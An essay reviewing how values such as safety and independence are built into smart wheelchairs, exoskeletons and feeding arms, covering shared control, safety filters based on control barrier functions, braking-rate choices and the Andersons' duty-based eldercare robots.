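# Building ethical values into assistive devices that act in real time

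## Devices that act on their users, and two ways a machine can carry a value

Assistive devices help people with impairments to move, reach, eat or act. Most, such as canes and thick-handled spoons, move only when someone moves them. Others have motors, sensors and a computer, and partly control themselves. These devices carry the user's body or work within centimetres of it, and they act in real time, meaning fast enough to affect a movement already under way. Designers have to decide beforehand how far the devices should protect users from harm and how far they should leave them free to do as they like. Engineers, philosophers, clinicians and users disagree about how to build values such as safety, independence and dignity into a machine, and about whether the machine should ever weigh those values against each other itself.

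### Wheelchairs, exoskeletons and arms

In *A Comprehensive Review of Smart Wheelchairs*, Leaman and La (2017) describe a smart wheelchair as typically a standard powered wheelchair with a computer and sensors added. The user drives with a joystick or, if that is impossible, with switches in the headrest or by sipping and puffing on a tube. Leaman and La list nearly forty institutions that built prototypes between 2005 and 2015. Few reached the market. In *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, Loke, Goh and colleagues (2026) count two commercial products that help with driving and need no changes to the building. One of them, LUCI, is an accessory that uses radar, ultrasound and depth cameras to detect walls, people, and the kerbs and drop-offs that can tip a chair over.

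A powered leg exoskeleton is a motorised brace. The US medical regulator, FDA, defines it in its *Product Classification* register as a prescription device worn over paralysed or weakened legs for medical purposes. Its control program usually has two levels, which the *Review on Portable-Powered Lower Limb Exoskeletons* calls decision and execution. The decision level uses the wearer's posture to work out whether he or she wants to stand, sit, walk or climb, and the execution level drives the motors accordingly. Medical exoskeletons typically play back predefined gaits, according to the *Review of Vision-Based Environmental Perception for Lower-Limb Exoskeleton Robots*, while models for healthy wearers follow the wearer's own motion. Much of the newest research concerns healthy wearers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), for example, built their survey *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance*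 around walking in healthy adults, who can catch themselves when the machine gets a step wrong, which paralysed wearers often cannot do. Exoskeletons are nonetheless moving out of the clinic. The trade publication Exoskeleton Report lists FDA clearance for Eve, Wandercraft's self-balancing exoskeleton for personal use.

Robotic arms fetch objects or bring food to the mouth. Obi, a table-top arm with its own bowls, is commercially available, and *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) tested a new utensil on it with people who need help eating. Researchers have run feeding robots in homes, offices and cafeterias, though *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) lists cost, complexity and limited adaptability as remaining barriers. Larger arms can move in more directions than a joystick can command at once, so steering one entirely by hand is slow and tiring, and some automation is almost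 unavoidable.

### A tenth of a second

All three kinds of device run a control loop in which the machine repeatedly senses, decides and moves. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) describes a wheelchair that works this way. A stereo camera measures the distance to objects in front of the chair. The computer looks for anything nearer than a set stopping distance, for instance 70 centimetres, and works out whether it is straight ahead or ahead to the left or right. A module between the joystick and the motors then blocks movement in that direction and leaves the others open. The system repeats this about 24 times a second. If the chair stays blocked for two seconds, a recorded voice suggests a way round ("try turning left").

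Other devices run at similar speeds. LUCI recalculates its speed limits ten times a second, and REACT, an experimental program that Loke and colleagues run on top of it, issues commands forty times a second. The hip exoskeleton in *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (2026) gets a motor command fifty times a second.

A remote-controlled wheelchair shows why nobody can be consulted at that pace. Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, found that their prototype takes about 48 milliseconds to get a reading from a camera and 90 from the laser scanner. For a comparable remote-control system, they cite a delay of 0.2 seconds for commands and up to 1.2 seconds for video. During a combined delay of 1.4 seconds, a chair moving at 0.75 metres a second would travel just over a metre, before allowing any time for the remote operator to think. That speed is the maximum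 for the research chair that Kille, Panchea and colleagues (2026) used in *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human-Robot Interaction*. Chandra and colleagues specify an automatic stop for obstacles within 50 centimetres. Their design accordingly gives top priority to an emergency button, followed by the on-board sensors, which may stop the chair but never steer it, then the occupant's joystick, and finally the remote operator.

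The occupant is present, but asking her takes time too. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Ben Byford argues that in many such settings people could not make any considered decision. This applies only to the fast part of the work. Leaman and La describe most smart wheelchairs as having a quick reactive layer at the bottom and slower planning above it. Slower decisions leave plenty of time to ask the user which room she wants to go to or what she would like to eat next. In the fast part, a value can affect what the device does only if it is already in the program or the user acts on it through the joystick.

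### Who is driving

In shared control, the user's command and a program's command together determine what the device does. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes several forms of it, which fall between manual driving and full automation. The user and the program can take turns, switching at set points. They can split the task, so that the user positions an arm while the program turns the gripper. Or the program can blend the two commands continuously, in a proportion that may change from moment to moment. Kille and colleagues use the term "shared control" only for continuous blending and exclude any system that overrides the user. In their chair, which a person pushes from behind, the program adds a turning correction and leaves the forward speed to the person.

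Most smart wheelchairs do override, so the narrower definition would exclude them. An override occurs when one party's command replaces or cancels the other's, and either party can override the other. When LUCI detects a wall, it caps the speed, overriding the user's joystick command. The user can override LUCI by pressing the override button on its dashboard. If the user's command is unsafe and LUCI has already cut it heavily, REACT goes further and picks a different heading nearby.

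The same model of wheelchair can be set up for almost any level of automation. Loke and colleagues used a Quickie 500M with LUCI to intervene as little as possible. In *A Hybrid Multi-Goal Path Planning Framework for Powered Wheelchairs in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the same model, also fitted with LUCI, drives itself, but LUCI's safety layer is switched off and the researchers' own planning program handles all obstacle avoidance. The *CoNav Chair* (2025) study compared manual, shared and autonomous driving on one chair and found that people used the joystick about a quarter as much in shared mode as in manual mode.

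That relief can come with a weaker sense of agency. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 participants guided a robotic arm towards objects while the program's share of control varied. A larger share improved performance but weakened the participants' sense that they were the ones acting. The participants came from a broad population, so the result may not apply to people who depend on a robotic arm every day. But it fits what users with limited arm mobility said in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024). None of them wanted the highest levels of automation, although they agreed that some automation would be useful or even essential.

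### Too little protection and too much

People who cannot drive a standard powered wheelchair safely often do not get one. Loke and colleagues point out that this excludes people with higher levels of disability, who would arguably gain the most from moving independently. This also happens in residential care. How and colleagues cite an estimate that about 65% of older adults in Canadian institutions have a cognitive impairment, and they report that many institutions ban powered wheelchairs for fear of collisions. Other institutions screen drivers, and residents who fail lose their means of getting around alone.

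The people affected have little in common medically. *Development of a New Negative Obstacle Sensor for Augmented Electric Wheelchair* describes impairments of movement, vision and cognition in many combinations, and notes that one person's abilities can change within a day with fatigue or mood. A single yes-or-no assessment suits such a person poorly. The strongest practical reason for building a chair that intervenes when necessary is that it might let some people pass who now fail.

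Too much help can also do harm. *A robotic wheelchair trainer* warns that a semi-autonomous chair could keep its user from ever learning to drive. This is a conjecture, and a little evidence suggests that good design can avoid the problem. How and colleagues summarise a British project in which four children with cerebral palsy trained on a smart wheelchair for eight weeks. Their trainers reduced the chair's assistance as the children improved, and three of the four developed at least three independent driving skills. Adults, by contrast, can resist help. How and colleagues note that in trials of another chair, which always shared the steering with its user, drivers with high cognitive ability may have fought the assistance.

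### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

So a designer has to build some balance between protection and freedom into the machine. The usual vocabulary for the ways of doing this comes from the philosopher James Moor, who distinguishes four kinds of agent in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007).

An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. An ordinary powered wheelchair without sensors is one, since it gives its user freedom and can also run over someone's foot. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety, built into its design, and responds automatically to fixed situations. How and colleagues' chair, which stops short of a walking frame, is an implicit agent. An explicit ethical agent has general principles, or acts as if it had them, and can work out what to do when they conflict. A feeding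 arm would qualify if its program represented both the user's wish to eat at her own pace and the danger of choking, and chose each movement by weighing the two. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor's main example is a normal adult human, so the example in assistive care is a human carer who feeds the user.

The practical choice for a device designer is between implicit and explicit ethical agents. Moor thought that to aim only for implicit agents was "to be content with too little". But he added that even if a robot were perfectly competent to decide what a person should have for her next meal, she would still be justified in wanting to decide for herself. This reservation matters a good deal for assistive devices.

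The line between implicit and explicit is hard to draw. Moor acknowledged that it may sometimes be "only a matter of degree". The roboticist Alan Winfield, in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), classed his own experimental robot as explicit because it simulates the consequences of each action and then applies rules for minimising harm. He also conceded that those rules are hard-coded and that the robot cannot justify its choices.

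Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, would probably class such a robot as an implicit ethical agent, not an explicit one, because on their account a machine that merely calculates which action scores best on a given table of numbers is still implicit. They also object to Moor's method, which requires examining the machine's internal logic, because complex systems are too opaque for that. They instead judge a machine from the outside, and call it explicit if observers have a theory of which actions are ethical that predicts its behaviour better than any rival theory, and if nobody can guarantee that it will always choose one of those actions. A robotic floor cleaner working near a staircase is implicit if its manufacturer can prove that it will never push a toddler down the stairs. It may be explicit if the manufacturer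 can say only that it takes such dangers into account and generally avoids them. For Dyrkolbotn and colleagues the difference matters legally, since a failure in an implicit agent is a product defect, whereas an explicit agent calls for something closer to a standard of due care.

The dispute applies to REACT, a program that helps steer a real wheelchair. When the program steps in, it compares 21 possible headings. A heading loses up to about 52 points for departing from the one the user chose, and gains up to 125 for the speed that the surroundings safely allow. The program contains only angles and speed limits, although its scoring could be described as weighing independence against safety. The engineers made the ethical judgement when they fixed the weights. A workable test of whether a program is explicit is whether it represents a value or principle and uses it to choose, and by that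 test REACT is implicit. If users could state how much their independence mattered to them, and the program consulted the answer, it would be somewhat more explicit, so Moor was probably right that the distinction is a matter of degree. The complaint about opacity has force against systems that learn, but much less against a short deterministic program like this one, which anybody can read.

### Five views

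Five views compete on how to build values into these devices.

- Engineers should give the device fixed limits and a safety filter, a program that passes a command through unless it would break a limit and then changes it, and should leave ethical reasoning out.
- The device should represent values such as independence and dignity and weigh them itself, because no designer can foresee every situation.
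- Safety should have strict priority, and among the actions that it permits the device should choose by the user's own values, as Adam Poulsen proposes in Poulsen and colleagues for care robots.
- The user should have the last word even when the choice carries some danger, because people with disabilities are entitled to take ordinary risks, a principle called dignity of risk.
- People should settle the rules before the device moves, and audit afterwards what it did.

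Some of the disagreement is about facts. The case for letting a program override the user's command depends heavily on whether doing so reduces harm to users. It also depends on whether the device has a safe state, a condition it can enter at any time without hurting anyone. A wheelchair can usually stand still, but an exoskeleton in mid-stride cannot, and a feeding arm may have a fork in someone's mouth. Language models can now discuss principles fluently, which makes the second view look more practical than it did in Moor's day, provided that a model can be fast and dependable enough for a moving machine. The rest is about whether the engineer, the user, the prescribing clinician or a regulator should decide how much risk is acceptable.

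## The case for fixed safety limits and no ethical reasoning

Many everyday machines can injure people, and engineers have made most of them tolerably safe without giving them any ethical reasoning. Lawnmowers have blade guards, and lift doors have sensors that stop them from closing on passengers. Where a guard is not enough, people restrict where the machine is used, for example by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, apply the same approach to robots. If a robot might hurt somebody, they argue, it needs safety features, and calling it "moral" adds nothing. They were responding to researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to give machines moral reasoning. One of these researchers, Matthias Scheutz, had written that only morally competent robots could minimize harm to people.

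Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examine several reasons for building moral machines, and preventing harm is the only one they reduce to safety. They reject the others on separate grounds. Some machine ethicists argue that complex robots need ethics because they are unpredictable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people can restrict where such robots work. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, but it can do no harm on a Go board. Others hope that moral machines would earn public trust. To van Wynsberghe and Robbins, this seems inconsistent with expecting the same machines to be unpredictable. They also reject the idea that machines might reason about morality better than people, because there is no agreed standard for judging moral reasoning. They therefore want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics. Alan Winfield, a contributor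 to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, thought this premature because in 2019 nobody had begun to develop such robots commercially.

The argument for restricting where a system can operate works poorly for assistive devices. A Go program loses nothing by staying on the board, but a wheelchair that can operate only in approved places confines its user to those places too. Predictability is a better argument for fixed limits. A user who knows that her chair always slows down two metres from a wall can allow for it, as drivers allow for the brakes of a familiar car. She could not do so if the chair decided anew at every doorway how much weight to give her independence.

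Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it. Their example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and alerts the human operator, who decides what to do. A wheelchair user can likewise make the moral decisions, except when the chair must act before the user has time to decide.

The philosopher Alejandro Rosas argues, in his contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, that designers can do the moral reasoning beforehand and give the device rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". The program doesn't contain the principles behind the rules. He compares such a device to a cash machine, whose dealings with customers are honest because its programmers worked out what honesty requires in the few situations it handles. A healthcare robot can likewise treat a patient's needs and spoken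 requests as further facts and respond to them properly without any moral premise, though establishing the facts may take a great deal of skill.

Rosas limits this to narrow domains. He expects that robots able to learn about anything and move around freely will need moral reasoning, and that even a care robot may need some if it is meant to make a patient feel cared for as a friend would. A wheelchair goes almost anywhere, but its domain is narrow in the sense that its fast layer deals with few kinds of fact, mainly distances, speeds and the slope of the ground. A feeding arm's domain is wider, since a turned head could mean a refusal, a cough or a wish to talk.

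Moral judgement would be a nuisance in some devices. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what a robot should do when an elderly person at home wants a fourth glass of wine, to show how hard it is to program the right answer. The philosopher Erica Neely, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, thinks the answer depends on what the robot is for. A robot that looks after its owner's health should probably refuse, although she adds that patients may decline treatment and that in palliative care the wine might do more good than harm. A robot that merely extends its owner's reach, as most assistive arms do, should fetch the glass, just as a hand-held grabber will pick up either a sock or a syringe.

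### The objection that ethics is more than safety

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept this objection and make it themselves, saying that ethics includes rights, freedoms and ideas of the good life, which safety does not fully cover. They complain that machine ethicists say "moral" when they mean "safe". The philosopher Fabio Fossa, writing in Poulsen and colleagues, finds Van Wynsberghe and Robbins' position confused, because if ethics is more than safety, building safe robots leaves the rest of ethics unaddressed. He imagines a robot that keeps feeding a patient who is weak but of sound judgement and has decided to stop eating. The robot never hurts her physically and stays within every safety limit, but it still does her a serious wrong.

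This is the best counterexample in the exchange, and it shows that a device can be unacceptable even if it injures nobody. It does not show that the arm has to reason, because a designer who anticipated refusal could add a rule that a closed mouth or a "no" ends the meal. A harder case is a patient whose judgement comes and goes, because somebody must decide whether today's refusal counts, and no list of facts seems to settle that. But "stop and call a carer" is also a rule of Rosas's kind, and it is unclear why the arm should decide instead of the carer.

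Adam Poulsen replies that good care depends on the person receiving it. He argues that a robot that ignores what an individual values can cause psychological harm, for instance by failing to notice that she needs company. However, he would leave explicit ethical reasoning out of a surgical robot. He is right that good care varies from person to person, and this counts against a single set of limits for everybody. It counts less against fixed limits in general, since a clinician or the user can enter a preference as a number before the journey and the program can then apply it mechanically. To show that the device must reason, Poulsen also needs to assume that the right balance shifts during use in ways that nobody could have listed in advance. That is plausible for a robot that keeps someone company, but much less so for a wheelchair approaching a door frame.

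Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, object that ethics is about the best action, which may not be harmless. A robot minding a small child might be right to push him over to keep him from running in front of a car. This is a sound objection to any flat ban on contact. A wheelchair with such a ban could hold its user in the road when the only way out of a car's path was to scrape past a bollard. Engineers can write a ranking of harms into the limits, so that the chair accepts a light bump to avoid a heavy one without any ethical reasoning. But somebody has to think of each exception in advance, and the list has no natural end. The Andersons are also more cautious than their critics suggest, because they would not let a machine act autonomously at all where people do not agree on the right behaviour.

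Winfield describes a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole in the pavement. The act keeps the child safe, but it is also moral because of the intention behind it. He grants that robots have no intentions, but argues that an ethical robot embodies those of its designers. This defence of moral machines would make a lift door with a sensor as moral as the robot, since whoever fitted the sensor also meant well. Winfield is right, however, that a safety feature implements a designer's moral decision. He is sceptical about putting explicitly ethical robots to practical use, partly because changing less than one line of code made an experimental one aggressive, though an attacker could also do a good deal of damage by altering one number in a safety filter.

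Ben Byford has a more practical worry, that a machine with only safety rules may do nothing when it meets a situation its programmers did not foresee. That matters less for a wheelchair, which can usually stop safely, than for an exoskeleton. Together, the replies make a good case for more thoughtful rules and a weaker one for moral reasoning in the machine, at least where decisions are physical and fast. How well rules can handle such decisions depends on the engineering.

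### How a safety filter works

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, describes a safety filter as a monitor that evaluates each proposed command and an intervention mechanism that replaces the unsafe ones. The monitor has to predict the effects of a command because, as *Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out, an action that breaks no limit now can still lead to a state in which nothing can prevent an accident. For example, a wheelchair moving towards a wall half a metre away at 5 km/h will probably hit it whatever the user does next.

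So engineers begin by defining a set of safe states. For a chair driving straight at a wall, the state consists of its distance from the wall, d, and its speed, v. If the chair can brake at a steady rate a, it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Subtracting this from the distance available gives the room to spare:

h = d − v²/2a

A state is safe when h, a function of the machine's state, is zero or more. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives a general method for finding the safe states of more complicated machines. The engineer picks an evasive manoeuvre, such as rapid braking or a swerve, and calculates where it would lead from each state. The safe states are those from which the manoeuvre would never break the limit.

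Next comes the test of each command. The filter predicts how the command would change h. A result from the 1940s, due to the mathematician Nagumo, is that a system stays inside its safe set if and only if h is not falling when it reaches the edge. A filter that relied on this alone could let the user drive at full speed until there was no room to spare and then brake as hard as it was able to. The control barrier condition of Ames and colleagues applies throughout the set, and in its simplest form it reads:

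rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. When there is plenty of room, h is large and may shrink quickly. As h approaches zero, the rate at which it may shrink also approaches zero, so the chair can come up to the edge of the set but not cross it. If a sensor or model error puts the chair slightly outside, h is negative and the condition requires h to rise, which brings the chair back.

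Finally, if the user's command satisfies the condition, the filter sends it to the motors unchanged. Otherwise, the filter sends the closest command that does satisfy it, meaning the one with the smallest squared difference from the user's. For a chair driving straight ahead, the condition holds as long as the chair's acceleration is no more than a(αh/v − 1), where a negative value means braking.

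Suppose the chair's maximum braking rate, a, is 0.5 m/s² and α is 1 per second. A user doing 5 km/h may still speed up a little when she is four metres from the wall. At 3.3 metres she can hold her speed but not increase it. If she were still doing 5 km/h at 2.6 metres, the filter would brake at about 0.26 m/s², and at 1.9 metres at the full 0.5. She can back away at any point. If the command includes steering as well as speed, the closest safe command may be a slight turn.

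People seem to feel more in control when a safety filter intervenes early and gently. In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) put 83 people in a car-racing simulator. One group drove with a filter that waited until the last possible moment and then took over completely, another with a filter that made the smallest sufficient change, and a third with no filter. The smallest-change filter intervened during 30% of the session, compared with 20% for the last-moment filter, but its corrections were on average about 40% smaller. Drivers with the last-moment filter felt less in control than they had without it. Those with the smallest-change filter felt about as much in control as unassisted drivers, and they left the track significantly less often. Neither filter significantly reduced collisions with the other car. The participants were racing in a simulator that did not move, so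 the study gives reason to expect a similar result for wheelchair users but does not establish one.

The mathematics also works on real machines. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, fitted a filter based on barrier functions to a modified F-16 and had a human pilot try to break its limits on altitude, airspace and g-force. The filter passed all 14 test points, though g-force went over the limit by fractions of a g because the engineers had capped the command and the aircraft responded with a slight lag. The filter blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and gives the manoeuvre more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. In the altitude test the pilot always kept some control, and the filter did not resist commands to fly away from a limit.

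An F-16's instruments measure altitude and position directly, but a wheelchair has the harder task of detecting walls, people and kerbs with cameras and other sensors. The guarantee covers only what the filter has information about, so a glass door that the sensors miss is left out of h. *Physical AI* lists the other requirements: fresh estimates of the machine's state with justified bounds on their error, a correction that the machine can carry out, and a fallback in case the calculation fails. These conditions are demanding, but an engineer can test for each of them, while it is much less clear how anyone would test whether a chair had weighed dignity correctly.

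In shared control, engineers must also decide which command the filter acts on. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the filter after the user's and the program's commands are blended, so that it overrides both. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) leaves the user's input unchanged and adjusts only the program's contribution, so the filter can counter the user's input only through the assistance the program adds.

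### What a braking limit decides

Somebody has to choose the braking rate a, which appears in the formula as a technical constant, and the choice affects where a person can comfortably go. At 5 km/h (1.39 m/s), a chair that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs 1.39²/(2 × 0.5), or about 1.9 metres, to stop. At 1.0 m/s² it needs about one metre. Each tenth of a second of sensor delay adds 14 centimetres to either distance.

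Suppose a user is in a crowded shop with one metre of clear floor ahead of her. The chair with the harder brakes can continue at 5 km/h. The gentler one has to slow to 3.6 km/h, or to about 2.5 km/h with half a metre clear. A chair that brakes gently therefore has to enter narrow spaces slowly, and it cannot enter them if the engineer has also added a fixed margin. The 70-centimetre stopping distance in How and colleagues' wheelchair would keep a user away from her own desk however slowly she approached it.

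In *Effects of deceleration profiles and driving speed on usability and user perception*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 people ride a self-driving wheelchair along a corridor. Each person tried five rates of braking and, separately, five speeds, then named the best and the worst. The table lists their choices alongside the distances calculated from the formula.

| Braking rate (m/s²) | Distance to stop from 5 km/h | Highest speed with 1 m clear | Named it best | Named it worst |
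|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.8 m | 2.3 km/h | 3 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 m | 3.2 km/h | 8 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 m | 3.9 km/h | 7 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 m | 4.6 km/h | 1 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 m | 5.1 km/h | 1 | 11 |

Fifteen of the 20 participants preferred braking at 0.4 or 0.6 m/s², and Jeong and colleagues recommend that range to designers. Most participants least liked the rate that gives a user the most freedom in a crowd. But they were riding along a straight corridor, where hard braking had no benefit. Someone who had just spent ten minutes moving slowly through a crowded railway station might have answered differently.

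All 20 participants were able-bodied and in their twenties. The study therefore leaves out older adults and people with physical impairments, who make up most of those who need such a chair. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite earlier research in which people with spinal cord injuries had difficulty staying upright during sudden braking. For such a person, even 0.6 m/s² might be too much, but an experienced user with good trunk control and a well-fitted seat might accept 1.0 m/s². The study also relied on ratings and did not measure how far anyone's body moved.

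The participants rated 3 km/h the safest speed, with an average of 6.4 out of 7 against 4.7 for 5 km/h. Yet 11 of them named 5 km/h the best speed and only four named 3 km/h. Most were willing to feel somewhat less safe in order to go faster, so a designer who set the speed by perceived safety alone would have overruled them.

Other settings involve similar judgements. A small α makes the filter intervene early and smoothly, but it also slows a user who could have stopped in time by herself. The allowance for error matters too. *U-OBCA* (2026) simulated a smart wheelchair among fixed and moving obstacles in a corridor, and found that one planning method took it too close to them, while methods that approximated shapes with ellipses gave more cautious paths. The engineer also has to make assumptions about how other people will behave. Oh and colleagues chose not to train their filter against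 a rival driver who was trying to cause a crash, because such a filter would have made overtaking impossible. They accepted some risk of collision so that the cars could race. Similarly, a wheelchair whose filter allowed for every pedestrian suddenly stepping into its path would hardly move in a crowd.

Oh and colleagues call the conditions under which a machine must operate safely "a social contract" between its operator, the public and policymakers. That overstates the agreement behind most wheelchair settings, since nobody has asked the public or the user. But someone can argue for fixed limits and still accept that the settings reflect values. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want people to keep the moral decisions, and choosing a braking rate is one of them. A therapist could set it at 0.3 m/s² for a client who tips forward easily and at 1.0 m/s² for one who commutes through a station, and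 the program would work the same way for both. If nobody chooses a rate for the individual user, her chair brakes at the rate the engineer thought reasonable.

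## The case for devices that reason about values

A therapist can set a wheelchair's braking rate in advance because everyone knows the chair will have to brake. Susan and Michael Anderson doubt that designers can foresee all of a machine's choices. In *Robot Be Good* (2010), they imagine a robot in the day room of an assisted-living home, where two residents want the television remote to watch different programmes. The robot hands it to one of them and explains to the other that she saw her favourite the day before. A safety limit doesn't help here because nobody is in danger, and doing nothing would disappoint both residents.

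In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson want a principle that ranks everything the robot could do at a given moment, so that it can choose the best action. A safety filter would not satisfy them because it allows both kind and pointless actions, as long as they are harmless. A robot with a ranking principle might fetch a nurse for a resident in distress, while a merely safe one would only avoid bumping into the resident.

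They also argue that a robot alone with a person will meet choices its designers did not foresee, and that programming an answer to each in advance would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. Designers could forbid every action that might raise an ethical question, but the robot would then be much less useful. In their contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons add that there are too few human carers. Someone who wants to stay at home and has no carer may have to choose between a robot that makes imperfect decisions and no help at all.

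### Turning duties into numbers

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, began with the theory easiest to program, the utilitarian view that the right action produces the greatest balance of pleasure over displeasure. Their program JEREMY took a rating from −2 to 2 of how much an action would please or displease each person, multiplied each rating by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and added up the results. But the theory could allow someone to kill one person to save five, which most ethicists reject.

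The Andersons turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, each binding unless a stronger one overrides it. People should keep their promises, for example, but may break a trivial one to prevent serious harm. Ross left people to settle such conflicts by intuition, which does not help a programmer. The Andersons' method starts from intuitions about particular cases and extracts a rule that a machine can apply.

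They tried it on a familiar medical problem. A patient refuses a treatment, and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change his mind. Three duties may conflict: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. An ethicist scores both actions on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for full satisfaction, and says which action is right. The program learned from these four cases, with scores in the order harm, good, autonomy:

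| The patient refuses | Try again | Accept | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | 2, 2, −1 | −2, −2, 2 | Accept |
| A drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy, having convinced himself that he has no cancer | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | Try again |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, probably out of depression | 0, 2, −1 | 0, −2, 1 | Try again |

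Accepting a patient's refusal scores 2 on autonomy only if the decision is fully autonomous, meaning that the patient understands his situation and is free of outside pressure and of things like pain or irrational fear. Otherwise, accepting it scores 1.

The program subtracts the scores of one action from those of the other. In the chemotherapy case, trying again is 2 better on harm, 2 better on good and 2 worse on autonomy. The program then uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for rules covering all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. According to the rules it found, the doctor should try again if doing so is at least 1 better on harm or at least 3 better on good, and no more than 2 worse on autonomy. If the refusal is fully autonomous, trying again is 3 worse on autonomy, so the doctor must accept the refusal even if the patient will die.

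This type of dilemma has 18 possible cases on the Andersons' scoring, and the rules also covered the 14 that the program had not seen. The test is modest because there are so few cases and the right answers came from the work of two bioethicists and from the project's own ethicist. But the program did specify how much lost benefit is needed to justify pressing a patient when no harm is at stake, which Ross had left vague.

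### When the robot reports a refusal

In 2010 the Andersons put a principle of this kind into Nao, a small humanoid robot. As far as they knew, it was the first robot to act on an ethical principle. Nao can walk to a patient, bring him his medicine and remind him to take it. If he refuses, it can email an overseer, typically his doctor. The doctor enters beforehand the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do, how long that harm would take to develop, the most benefit the patient could lose, and how long that loss would take. As time passes, the robot recalculates how far each action satisfies or violates each duty.

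Anderson and Anderson score each action from −1 to 1 on harm and autonomy, and from −2 to 2 on benefit. When silence would do harm, notifying scores 1 on harm and −1 on autonomy, and not notifying scores the reverse, so notifying is 2 better on harm and 2 worse on autonomy. Under their principle, the robot should notify someone if that is at least 1 better on harm or at least 3 better on benefit. The harm condition is met here, so the robot should notify. A third clause covers cases in which notifying is at most 1 worse on autonomy, so it does not apply.

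To see when the robot would act, suppose a patient refuses a tablet at 10 a.m. and the stakes rise evenly until 2 p.m. Suppose also that each rise in the stakes raises the score for notifying by as much as it lowers the score for silence.

| At stake by 2 pm | Advantage of notifying at 11, 12, 1 and 2 | Advantage required | Robot notifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some comfort (benefit of 1) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 3 | Never |
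| A large benefit (2) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | At 1 pm |
| Some harm (1) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 1 | At noon |

The robot lets a patient skip a dose if he wants to and would lose only a little comfort, but it reports him at noon if he is likely to come to harm. This seems sensible, and it is hard to get from a single rule such as "report every missed dose".

However, the reminder robot's principle lacks a condition that protected the hospital patient, whose doctor had to accept a fully autonomous refusal whatever the harm. The robot's scale for autonomy has no value for a refusal that should always stand. It will report any refusal that is harmful enough, although the Andersons assume that its patient is a competent adult. If the religious patient in the first table lived with this robot, it would email his doctor. The email would not force him to take a tablet, and the doctor could still accept his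 refusal, but a resident may have good reasons for not wanting her doctor to hear about every tablet she declines.

### The later eldercare robot

In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017) expanded Nao's role to six possible actions and seven duties. The program tracks ten facts, such as whether the battery is low, whether a reminder is due and whether the patient has refused medication or has not moved for a long time. It uses these facts to score every action on every duty. In the example below, a reminder is evidently due. The table omits the duties to prevent harm, isolation and immobility because they score zero for all six actions.

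| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready for use | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The principle selects "remind". Simple addition would not have selected it, because charging, reminding and looking for a task all total −1. Anderson and colleagues had argued in 2006 that fixed weights were too crude to express how duties relate to each other, and this example gives their argument some support. The robot then carries out the selected action through a series of movements that the Andersons do not treat as ethically significant. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) describe the method working in a simulated robot and a real one.

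Such a robot can also explain a decision by naming the clause that determined it, and its makers can trace that clause to the cases it is based on. A relative who asks why the robot emailed the doctor would get a better answer than most software can give.

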